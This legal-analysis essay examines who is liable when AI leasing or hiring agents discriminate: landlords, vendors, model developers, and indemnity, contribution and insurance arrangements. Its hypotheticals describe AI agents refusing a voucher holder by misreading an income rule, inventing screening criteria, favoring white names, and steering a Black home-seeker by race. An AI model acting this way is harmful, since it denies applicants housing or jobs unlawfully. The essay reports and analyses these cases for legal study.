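The present rule, which treats AI as a tool, is probably better for rejected applicants than agency law. A principal can sometimes avoid liability by showing that its legal agent acted outside the scope of its work, but a landlord cannot easily argue that about a tool. The legal scholar Matthew Oliver, quoted by Kolt, warns that applying agency law to AI could reward businesses for failing to control the programs they run, because a principal's liability depends on its control.

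### "Electronic agents"

Statutes on electronic transactions call a program that acts without a person reviewing each step an "electronic agent", but they do not make it a legal agent. Under the U.S. E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract or other record is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to create it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Forty-nine states have adopted a similar model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's statute, which lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what they had agreed to.

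Under these laws, if an AI agent offers a Black tenant a higher rent and she signs the lease, the landlord cannot disown the offer by arguing that no employee saw it. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that the decision to deploy the system counts as the intent that contract law requires.

E-SIGN, the federal law on electronic contracts and signatures, helps much less with a discrimination claim than with a contract dispute. It leaves other law to decide whether the property manager, the building's owner or the vendor is responsible for what the program does. It also deals with intent to make a contract rather than intent to discriminate. Deploying a leasing assistant shows that the manager meant to accept and refuse applicants, but not that it meant to refuse anyone because of race.

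### Whose purpose counts

If a landlord tells an AI agent to turn away Black applicants, the landlord's purpose is enough to establish liability, as iTutorGroup's would have been for its age limits. Liability is harder to decide when nobody gave such an order but an expert shows that changing the applicant's name changes the result.

The applicant could argue that this is still disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer acts "because of" sex if changing the employee's sex would have changed its decision. An expert can run that test on software far more easily than on a human manager. The landlord would reply that the employers in *Bostock* knew what they were acting on. It would also cite *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, in which the Court held that foreseeing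 harm to women is not the same as intending it.

If a human clerk secretly turned Black applicants away, the clerk's intent would be enough to make the landlord vicariously liable for intentional discrimination. Software has no legally recognized intent to attribute to the landlord, so replacing clerks with an AI agent could reduce the landlord's exposure to such claims.

Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by using an AI agent in place of a person, and they propose two methods. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or they could apply an objective standard and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably, even where a person who did the same thing as the program would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. The law often requires proof of a person's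 actual state of mind to protect human liberty, for example so that people are not afraid to speak, but Ayres and Balkin say this reason does not apply to programs.

The proposal was worked out for defamation and copyright, and it fits discrimination less neatly. Presuming intent would turn many disparate-impact cases into disparate-treatment cases, and the landlord would lose the chance to justify its practice. A reasonableness standard could instead favor landlords. A landlord that had tested its AI assistant carefully might win, although under *Meyer v. Holley* it would be liable for a clerk's discrimination however carefully it had trained the clerk.

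Gervais and Nay, like Ayres and Balkin, want courts to ascribe intentions to AI systems, but the two pairs propose different methods. Gervais and Nay would have courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat a system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and then attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind it. Ayres and Balkin would start from a presumption. Gervais and Nay therefore overstate their criticism when they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI has no mind and that responsibility must always lead back to a human. Against that view, they argue that legal intent has never depended on looking into minds, since courts convict corporations of crimes.

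No court appears to have adopted either approach in a discrimination case. The choice matters because Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and Regulation B no longer recognizes disparate impact. If a tester shows the landlord that the assistant favors white names and the landlord keeps using it unchanged, a jury could infer intent, though this evidence is not conclusive under *Feeney*.

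### The landlord writes the criteria

Suppose the property manager gives its rules to a vendor's AI agent, which runs on a developer's general-purpose model. One rule requires an income of three times the rent. The applicant earns $1,500 a month, and her voucher would pay $1,050 of the $1,500 rent, leaving her to pay $450. The AI agent compares her income with $4,500, three times the full rent, and refuses her. If it had applied the rule to her $450 share, she would have needed $1,350 and passed.

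The manager is liable if the rule has a disparate impact that the manager cannot justify, even if it trusted the software. WinnResidential told Connecticut's civil rights commission that it did not know the details behind its refusals because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit still attributed the screening choices to WinnResidential.

The vendor's position is close to CoreLogic's, and in a hiring case the vendor would resemble the spreadsheet maker in Judge Lin's example. But CrimSAFE did what its settings specified, while a language model has to interpret what the manager wrote. The AI agent could have read "the rent" in the manager's rule as the full rent or as the tenant's share. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) notes that agency law has a framework for deciding whether a legal agent stayed within its authority when the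 principal did not specify the precise act. A court might use that framework to treat any sensible reading of the rule as the manager's own, particularly if the manager could have defined the term or reviewed the refusals. If the vendor's system prompt told the AI agent to use the full rent, the vendor chose that reading.

The developer supplied a model that followed somebody else's rule, so it is even further from the refusal than the vendor.

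### The vendor's AI agent uses its own judgment

In this version, the vendor sells an AI agent that ranks applicants and sends refusals by itself. The manager chooses only how many viewings it wants each week.

The manager is still liable for its refusals. The vendor now has much less protection than CoreLogic had. The Second Circuit accepted the trial judge's finding that no landlord using CrimSAFE could reasonably think CoreLogic made its decisions, but this vendor's customers buy the product to make decisions for them. No employee's judgment comes between the AI agent's ranking and the refusal. Under *Staub*, the "cat's paw" case, even a genuine later decision breaks the causal link only if it has an independent origin and was not foreseeable. The SafeRent ruling also favors the applicant, but it decided only a motion to dismiss. The vendor's liability for its own conduct is therefore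 arguable, and the applicant has the better argument.

A job applicant would also have to show that the vendor was the employer's legal agent. Under Chang's test, the vendor plainly qualifies, because the employer has handed over the hiring decision itself. An appeals court has yet to resolve the objection that the employer does not control the vendor's methods.

The developer would argue that the vendor wrote the instructions, picked the model and could have tested the result. This argument should usually succeed, even if the bias came from the model's training, because the vendor chose to build a leasing product on that model. The argument is weaker if the developer helped adapt the model for tenant screening or assured the vendor that it was unbiased.

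### "Find me good tenants"

Next, the manager subscribes to a general-purpose AI agent directly from its developer, so the developer is also the vendor. The manager connects it to the leasing inbox and types, "Find me good tenants for the one-bedroom." The AI agent looks applicants up online and applies criteria the manager never chose. It favors long careers with well-known employers and refuses the voucher holder because her file contains no payslips.

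The property manager is liable for its own practice here too, but the applicant may find it harder to identify that practice. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims against promotions that an employer left to its supervisors' judgment. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it rejected a nationwide class action partly because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. One AI agent handling every application is more like a single supervisor than thousands of managers. But its criteria might change from one day to the next, and the landlord would then argue that there was no single practice to challenge. The applicant's best answer is that the practice was letting an AI agent choose tenants without criteria or review.

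The strength of the developer's defense depends on which part of its conduct the court examines. If the court focuses on training and releasing the model, the first-step rule favors the developer, because the manager's decision to use the model on applicants comes between the release and the refusal. If the court focuses on running the AI agent on the developer's servers, no separate decision comes between the agent's choice and the refusal. The criteria also came from the developer's system, whereas the Second Circuit rejected the cat's paw argument in CoreLogic's case because the screening policies were the landlord's. No court has had to choose between these two views of the developer's conduct.

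Depending on what the user asks the AI agent to do, the developer could also fall into a category that a statute covers. Judge Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency because it screened people who had already applied rather than finding candidates. An AI agent that an employer tells to "find me a good accountant" may search for candidates and write to them, which is much closer to procuring workers. A company that regularly sold that service to employers could be an employment agency under Title VII without being anyone's legal agent. In housing, a company might similarly be a consumer reporting agency if its AI agent gathers facts about rental applicants from the web and reports them to the landlord.

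### A personal AI agent that filters by race

In the last version, an individual gives the instructions, such as a home-seeker who asks her assistant to search only in mostly white neighborhoods. The Fair Housing Act does not restrict where a person chooses to live, so she has not broken it.

The liability of the company that sells the assistant is less certain. HUD's regulations on racial steering forbid restricting a home-seeker's choices because of race, by word or conduct, in ways that tend to maintain segregation. They are not limited to licensed brokers, and the company might in any case fit HUD's broad definition of "broker or agent".

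If the home-seeker only mentions that she is Black and asks for a safe area, and the assistant steers her to Black neighborhoods, as some older models did in the National Fair Housing Alliance's tests, the company faces a serious legal risk. Her race affected the advice, and because the company sold her the assistant directly, it has no vendor or landlord to blame. It could still argue that it had no discriminatory intent.

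If the user asked for white neighborhoods, the company has a better defense. In *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi* (1990), the Seventh Circuit distinguished a broker who steers customers because of race from one who follows customers' own preferences. An assistant that followed the preferences of users of every race would not be treating any of them worse. The result might be different if it added a racial preference that the user had not expressed.

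Suppose a small landlord tells a personal AI agent not to forward enquiries from Black applicants. The Fair Housing Act exempts most decisions about homes in an owner-occupied building with no more than four units. It also exempts some single-family houses whose owner has no more than three and rents them out without a broker. But the Civil Rights Act of 1866 forbids racial discrimination in renting property and has no such exemptions, as the Supreme Court held in *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), so the landlord is liable. An instruction to turn away families with children might be legal under federal law in an exempt building, but the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory advertisements and statements would still apply if the AI agent announced the policy.

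A landlord who uses the AI agent could lose the single-family exemption. The exemption does not apply if the owner uses the rental services of a person in the business of renting homes, which the Act defines to include anyone who has acted as an agent in at least two sales or rentals in the past year. A vendor that handles rentals as the legal agent of many small landlords might meet that definition. No court appears to have considered this.

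A human broker who carried out the racially discriminatory instruction would also be liable. It is less clear whether the company behind the AI agent would be liable, because its staff may not know about the instruction. The company would compare itself to Craigslist, which only gave people a place to post, while the applicant would argue that the product did the sorting itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents to obey the law, which would mean refusing such an instruction. The discrimination statutes do not expressly require that design, though a developer that adopted it would avoid the dispute.

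### The results

The table covers federal law and refusals to rent, except where it mentions hiring.

| Party | Liable for its own conduct? | Someone's legal agent? | Liable for others? | Role named by statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord, whoever supplied the criteria | Yes, if the practice is unlawful. Settled | Often the owner's. Settled | Yes, for employees and legal agents. Settled | None needed. Settled |
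| Vendor whose AI agent applies the landlord's criteria | No in the Second Circuit, on facts like CoreLogic's. Settled there, arguable elsewhere | Probably not. Arguable | Its own employees and legal agents. Settled | Consumer reporting agency, if it supplies outside records. Arguable |
| Vendor whose AI agent uses its own judgment | Probably. Arguable | Possibly, depending on control. Arguable | Its own employees and legal agents. Settled | Consumer reporting agency, if it gathers outside data. Arguable |
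| Developer that supplies a model to a vendor | Probably not. Untested | Probably not. Untested | Probably not. Untested | None apparent. Untested |
| Developer that sells an AI agent told to "find me good tenants" | Possibly. Untested | Possibly. Untested | Probably not. Untested | Employment agency, if it finds workers. Untested |
| Home-seeker who chooses neighborhoods by race | No. Settled | No. Settled | Probably not. Untested | None. Settled |
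| Small landlord who asks for a racial filter | Yes. Settled | No, if also the owner. Settled | Yes, for employees and legal agents. Settled | None needed. Settled |
| Company that sells the personal AI agent | Arguable if it steers unasked, untested if it obeys | Possibly. Untested | Probably not. Untested | HUD's "broker or agent". Arguable |

A leasing clerk who types her own unlawful racial instruction is also a user. She would be personally liable, and her employer would be vicariously liable.

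### What protects a developer

The best-known ruling in favor of a developer is *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case in a Georgia trial court. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI argued that its terms of use told people to take care with ChatGPT's output, "particularly in high-stakes contexts". In January 2024, the court nonetheless refused to dismiss the case, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024).

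OpenAI won Walters's defamation lawsuit in May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, gives the reasons. Riehl had seen the warnings, doubted the output and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters had no evidence that OpenAI was negligent. The judge refused to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as negligence in itself, because that would amount to strict liability. Walters also conceded he had suffered no actual damages. The ABA Journal reports that the judge relied on an expert's opinion that OpenAI led the industry in trying to avoid errors.

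Chang uses the case to show where vendor liability ends, since Riehl wrote the prompt and judged the answer himself, while Workday's customers allegedly handed the decision to Workday. The distinction is fair, but the ruling offers developers limited help in a discrimination case. A rejected applicant never sees the warnings, and she loses the apartment whether or not she believes what the AI agent wrote. Disparate-impact liability does not depend on negligence, so careful training would not be a complete defense.

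Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a stronger argument against liability, since Chang's test does not make them anyone's legal agent. That is not enough in housing, where a tenant can sue a company that is nobody's legal agent. The publisher would have to argue that it did not cause the discrimination, and that argument is also strong, because it does not run the model and somebody else decides to use it on applicants. Ayres and Balkin's approach is less favorable to publishers, since it would require designers to take reasonable care in choosing training material, testing and updating. A publisher can test a model before release but cannot update copies that others have already downloaded.

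Many developers also restrict how customers may use their AI. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. Anthropic's 2025 policy requires a qualified person to review such uses. The manager in the third version probably broke such rules if it let the AI agent refuse applicants on its own.

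Such a rule could support the developer's argument that the landlord's misuse caused the refusal, much as the Second Circuit counted it against WinnResidential that its on-site manager ignored an instruction to check the record. It is also evidence that the developer never agreed to choose tenants for anyone, and without agreement there is no agency. But a developer can also agree through its conduct. If the AI agent sends 200 refusals without asking whether anyone has reviewed them, and the developer charges for the work, a court may give the written rule little weight. Advertising the product to landlords would further weaken the developer's reliance on the rule.

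The policy also shows that the developer foresaw this use. Foreseeability alone does not establish proximate cause under the Fair Housing Act, but specific knowledge may matter more. If a fair housing group sent the developer transcripts showing discrimination by one landlord's account, and the developer kept serving that landlord, the applicant could cite HUD's rule on failing to stop a third party's discrimination. A developer that can suspend an account has some power to act, though HUD wrote the rule mainly with harassment in mind. The applicant could also sue under state laws against aiding discrimination. The developer would cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), an antiterrorism case in which the Supreme Court held that merely providing a generally available service to wrongdoers was not aiding them. The transcripts would be the applicant's best evidence that the developer did more than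 that, because they would show it knew of the discrimination and kept serving the landlord.

### Is there a gap above the landlord?

In the third version, present law would probably make the landlord liable but not the developer. Kolt suggests dividing responsibility instead according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to repair it. The landlord can write criteria and review refusals, but only the developer can retrain the model or make it request a reviewer. The developer will also usually have far more money. Kolt's criteria would therefore make some developers share liability that they now probably avoid.

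Kolt also draws on a rule that makes principals liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising their legal agents, and suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He doubts that limiting it to foreseeable harm makes sense when the behavior of AI agents is so hard to predict. He uses agency law as a model and does not claim that courts already apply it this way. He sees a drawback in holding specialized AI agents to a higher standard than general-purpose ones, because large developers might then leave specialized products to smaller companies that build them less safely. Current law already creates some of that incentive, since a vendor that builds a leasing product is easier to sue than the developer of a general-purpose assistant that can also do leasing.

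An applicant may still have a remedy when there is no one above the landlord to sue. Shruti Rajagopalan warns, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a responsible role. That is less of a problem in renting because somebody owns the apartment. Even if an AI system ran the company that owned it, which Gervais and Nay say the law of several states allows, the company would be liable. Under *Meyer*, however, the company's human owners would normally not be liable, so the applicant could win a judgment against a company with little money.

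When a landlord is exempt from the Fair Housing Act, a rejected applicant can be left with no federal claim. This could happen if a small landlord never mentioned race, but the AI agent turned Black applicants away because of a pattern it learned in training. The 1866 statute requires intentional discrimination, which the applicant may be unable to prove. The Fair Housing Act's exemption applies to the home itself, so it would probably protect the developer as well. Similarly, Title VII does not cover an employer with twelve workers, and a vendor cannot be liable as the legal agent of an exempt employer. Job applicants would then need a state law with a lower threshold, such as California's, which covers employers with five or more employees.

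If thirty landlords who are not exempt use the same AI agent and each refuses the same woman, she can sue them all, but none of them can change the model.

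## Who bears the cost: contracts, indemnity and insurance

If thirty landlords each paid damages to the same rejected woman, each might ask the company behind the AI agent for reimbursement. The outcome of that dispute between businesses would depend on their contracts, state law, and whether the discrimination statutes let one defendant pass its liability to another.

A landlord that has paid a discrimination claim may be able to recover money from its vendor through indemnity or contribution. Indemnity shifts the whole loss, usually because a contract promises it, while contribution makes each wrongdoer pay its own share. If the landlord paid $100,000 and the vendor was 40% at fault, a full indemnity would return $100,000 and contribution would return $40,000. Contribution normally requires the vendor to be liable to the applicant too, so a landlord could not get it from a company in CoreLogic's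 position. Indemnity depends on what the vendor promised, so it can cover a claim that the applicant could not have brought against the vendor.

A contract between a landlord and a vendor does not bind the applicant, who never signed it. A limit on the vendor's liability to the landlord therefore does not limit its liability to her.

### What the contracts say

Vendors' contracts usually make the customer responsible for legal compliance, as CoreLogic's did, and cap the vendor's liability. According to *The Universal Framework*, Workday's public guide to its standard contract, the company accepts unlimited liability for intellectual-property indemnity, gross negligence, willful misconduct, fraud and certain costs of a data breach, such as notifying the people affected. The cap applies to "any other damages and any other breaches".

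Discrimination is not among the exceptions to the cap. If an employer settled a disparate-impact claim over Workday's match scores, it could recover no more than the cap from Workday unless it proved gross negligence or worse. A vendor could defend treating copyright claims differently by saying that a copyright problem in its code is entirely its own doing, while a hiring disparity depends partly on the customer's settings. That argument is fair for a product like CrimSAFE but weak for a score whose criteria the vendor chose.

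In their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend customers against intellectual-property claims and capped most other liability at the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI's terms for individual users also prohibited using output about a person for "any purpose that could have a legal or material impact on that person", and gave housing, employment and credit as examples. Businesses that signed up under those individual terms had to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from their use. A landlord that used such an account to choose tenants might therefore have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own.

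### Would bargaining put the cost in the right place?

Chang argues that the law should hold the company that made the decision accountable, and that the vendor and employer can then negotiate to reallocate the risk. Chang says Workday already negotiates indemnity terms with its more than 10,000 customers.

That is hard to accept as a general description, because Workday's own guide describes the cap as a "fundamental principle" of the company's business model. Workday also supplies every customer with the same version of its software, so an employer cannot easily bargain for a differently designed score. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises software buyers, reports that smaller customers mostly get Workday's main agreement on a "take it or leave it" basis, while customers spending more than £500,000 a year routinely negotiate changes. The consultancy has an interest in saying that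 negotiation is worthwhile, but its account of small customers is plausible.

Bargaining also works best when both sides know the size of the risk. A vendor that has tested its score knows much more about the likely disparity than a landlord who has seen only a few hundred applicants. Courts might refuse to enforce even a well-informed bargain, because they have limited how far defendants can shift liability for discrimination. Chang does not discuss those rulings.

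### *Northwest Airlines* and job discrimination

From 1947 to 1974, Northwest Airlines paid its male cabin attendants, called pursers, more than its female ones, called stewardesses. Their unions had negotiated the wages. After a court found that the two jobs were equal, Northwest faced a bill of more than $2 million and sued the unions for a share.

In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held without dissent that an employer liable under Title VII or the Equal Pay Act has no right to contribution from a union, meaning it cannot make the union pay part of what the employer owes. The Court assumed that the female employees could have sued the unions, that the unions bore significant responsibility, and that it was unfair to make the airline pay everything. But Congress had written both statutes to regulate employers for the benefit of employees, and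 the Court refused to add contribution to their detailed remedies. The Third Circuit had recognized a right to contribution under Title VII in 1980, and the Supreme Court sent that case back for reconsideration.

An employer that loses a Title VII case over its hiring software has no federal right to make the vendor pay a share. The same applies to vendors. Derek Mobley sued only Workday, so if Workday lost on his Title VII claims, it would have no federal right to contribution from the employers that rejected him.

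*Northwest* did not involve a written indemnity or a claim under state law. A vendor sued under its contract would have to argue that Title VII also overrides the contract, and the closest rulings on that question come from disputes about inaccessible buildings.

### *Niles Bolton* and the building cases

Archstone, an apartment company, settled a suit alleging that 71 of its properties were inaccessible to people with disabilities. It agreed to pay $1.4 million and alter the buildings. The architecture firm Niles Bolton had designed 15 of the properties, and Archstone said that fixing those 15 would cost more than $2.5 million. The firm had promised in its contracts to indemnify Archstone, which sued it for all its losses on the 15 properties.

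The Fourth Circuit's *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton* (2010) held that federal law overrode an architect's promise to indemnify Archstone, an apartment owner. The court reasoned that owners would have less reason to comply with the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act if they could pass on the whole cost of violations. It rejected Archstone's breach of contract and negligence claims for the same reason, because they also sought 100% of its losses. Archstone had conceded that its duty to comply was nondelegable. A landlord today might cite *Meyer v. Holley* to contest that point, though the court's reasoning about incentives would remain.

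Archstone also tried to add a contribution claim after three years of evidence-gathering, during which it had refused to say how it divided the blame. The court held that the claim came too late and did not decide whether federal law bars a genuine claim for contribution.

In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM* (2017), the Ninth Circuit allowed Los Angeles to sue the contractors it had hired to design and build an airport bus terminal. Two disabled people had sued the city over the terminal. The contractors had agreed to cover claims "to the extent" that their own wrongdoing caused them, in one contract's wording. The court treated the city's claim as one for contribution, whatever the contract called it, and reasoned that blocking it would weaken the contractors' own incentive to comply.

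In *George v. Overall Creek Apartments, LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee applied the same distinction to the Fair Housing Act. A wheelchair user had sued over an apartment complex, and two of the companies she sued brought claims against its architect, again Niles Bolton. The judge dismissed their claim for indemnity but let them seek contribution. In 2009, another judge of the same court had rejected both kinds of claim. In 2023, federal courts allowed contribution claims under the Fair Housing Act in New York and under disability law in Illinois.

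Not every court agrees. According to The Habitat Group, an Illinois appeals court refused to let a public housing authority recover from its design firm, reasoning that Congress had deliberately left out both remedies.

So in housing cases a landlord has a reasonable chance of recovering the vendor's share in some courts and a poor chance of recovering everything. None of these rulings concerned software, and a vendor could argue that they don't apply to it. The Ninth Circuit stressed that cities have to hire contractors because they cannot build terminals themselves, though a landlord could reply that it cannot build a scoring model either. The court treated a city's failures in its own policies or oversight differently. Choosing the cut-off and letting the AI agent send refusals unreviewed are the landlord's own policies, so it would probably have to bear the cost of those.

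A landlord suing its vendor for contribution also has to argue that the score was discriminatory, which it may have spent years denying. The trial judge in Archstone's case noted that a party claiming contribution effectively admits some liability. The safest time to make the claim is therefore after settling with the applicants, but the landlord needs to preserve the evidence long before then.

### A $2 million settlement

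Suppose a landlord settles a class action over a screening score for $2 million, and a court finds the vendor of the score 70% responsible. The landlord pays the vendor $60,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees.

| Situation | Vendor pays | Landlord bears |
|---|---|---|
| Full indemnity, no cap, and the court enforces it | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Indemnity for the vendor's own share, no cap | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
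| Either indemnity, with the cap | $60,000 | $1,940,000 |
| No indemnity. State law allows contribution and the cap does not cover it | $1,400,000 | $600,000 |
| No indemnity, and contribution is barred or capped | $60,000 at most | $1,940,000 or more |

The Fourth Circuit's rule would bar the first result. The third is the most realistic for a landlord with a standard contract and some kind of indemnity. There, the vendor would pay 3% of the settlement, and the landlord's share would equal about 32 years of fees. The cap therefore matters more to most customers than the dispute over federal law. Whether it also limits a contribution claim depends on its wording, and many caps cover any claim "related to" the agreement.

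Colorado's replacement AI law, SB 26-189, may change this from January 1, 2027. It requires courts in state discrimination cases to divide responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, and it voids contract terms that indemnify either side for its own discrimination. The law's definition of "developer" is broad enough to cover a company that sells a screening product. It leaves other commercial terms alone, so the vendor would argue that its liability cap survives. The landlord could answer that a cap of $60,000 on a $1.4 million share has the forbidden "effect" of holding the vendor harmless. No court has considered the question.

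The ban does not apply when a customer uses the product in a way the developer neither intended nor marketed, if the developer met the law's disclosure duties. A developer that forbids using its general-purpose model to select tenants could therefore still require a landlord who did so to indemnify it.

### Insurance

The Colorado law expressly allows companies to insure against these claims. Employers often carry employment practices liability insurance, which typically covers discrimination claims by staff and job applicants. Some policies also cover claims by customers or tenants. Vendors usually rely on errors and omissions insurance, which covers failures in professional services.

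Whether insurance covers a discrimination claim can depend on the legal theory behind it. California law bars insurance for willful acts, and New York's insurance regulator has said since 1994 that companies may insure against disparate-impact and vicarious liability but not against their own intentional discrimination. A landlord facing both kinds of claim therefore has a reason to settle before a jury finds intent.

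Insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These would affect a leasing chatbot more than a conventional scoring system. General liability policies were also seldom the main source of payment for discrimination claims. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims that arise from almost any use of AI, for policies that include errors and omissions cover. If a vendor's policy contained that wording, customers relying on the vendor's indemnity could recover only what the vendor could pay from its own funds.

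Some insurers now sell cover for AI systems that perform worse than expected. This cover may not extend to discrimination claims, because a tenant-screening score can predict unpaid rent as accurately as the vendor promised and still have an unlawful disparate impact.

### What the parties have reason to do

A contract that caps the vendor's liability to the landlord gives the vendor little reason to redesign a discriminatory score, even if the landlord loses heavily. But the cap does not apply to claims by applicants. SafeRent agreed to stop scoring voucher holders after tenants sued it directly. Where applicants cannot hold the vendor liable, as in CoreLogic's case, the vendor risks little beyond its capped liability and lost customers, and the landlord bears the losses from a design it cannot change.

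A vendor that finds a serious disparity and ships the product anyway risks a finding of gross negligence or willful misconduct. Such a finding would remove Workday's liability cap, for example. This gives vendors a good reason to fix what tests reveal, but also a reason not to test, or to have lawyers run the tests and keep the results privileged, as Workday did. Customers could counter this by requiring vendors to share their results as a condition of buying, and insurers could do the same before issuing a policy.

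Landlords and employers have the strongest reason to keep records, because contribution depends on proving the vendor's share and the vendor holds much of the evidence. Colorado will require developers and deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. That is longer than the two years a tenant has to sue under the Fair Housing Act but shorter than the five years a borrower has under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender would need its contract to require a longer period.

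A deployer with any bargaining power should ask for an indemnity limited to the vendor's own fault, since the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim on those terms and the Fourth Circuit refused a broader one. It should also ask for a separate, higher cap for discrimination claims. Without that cap, the landlord in the example would win on indemnity but collect only $60,000.
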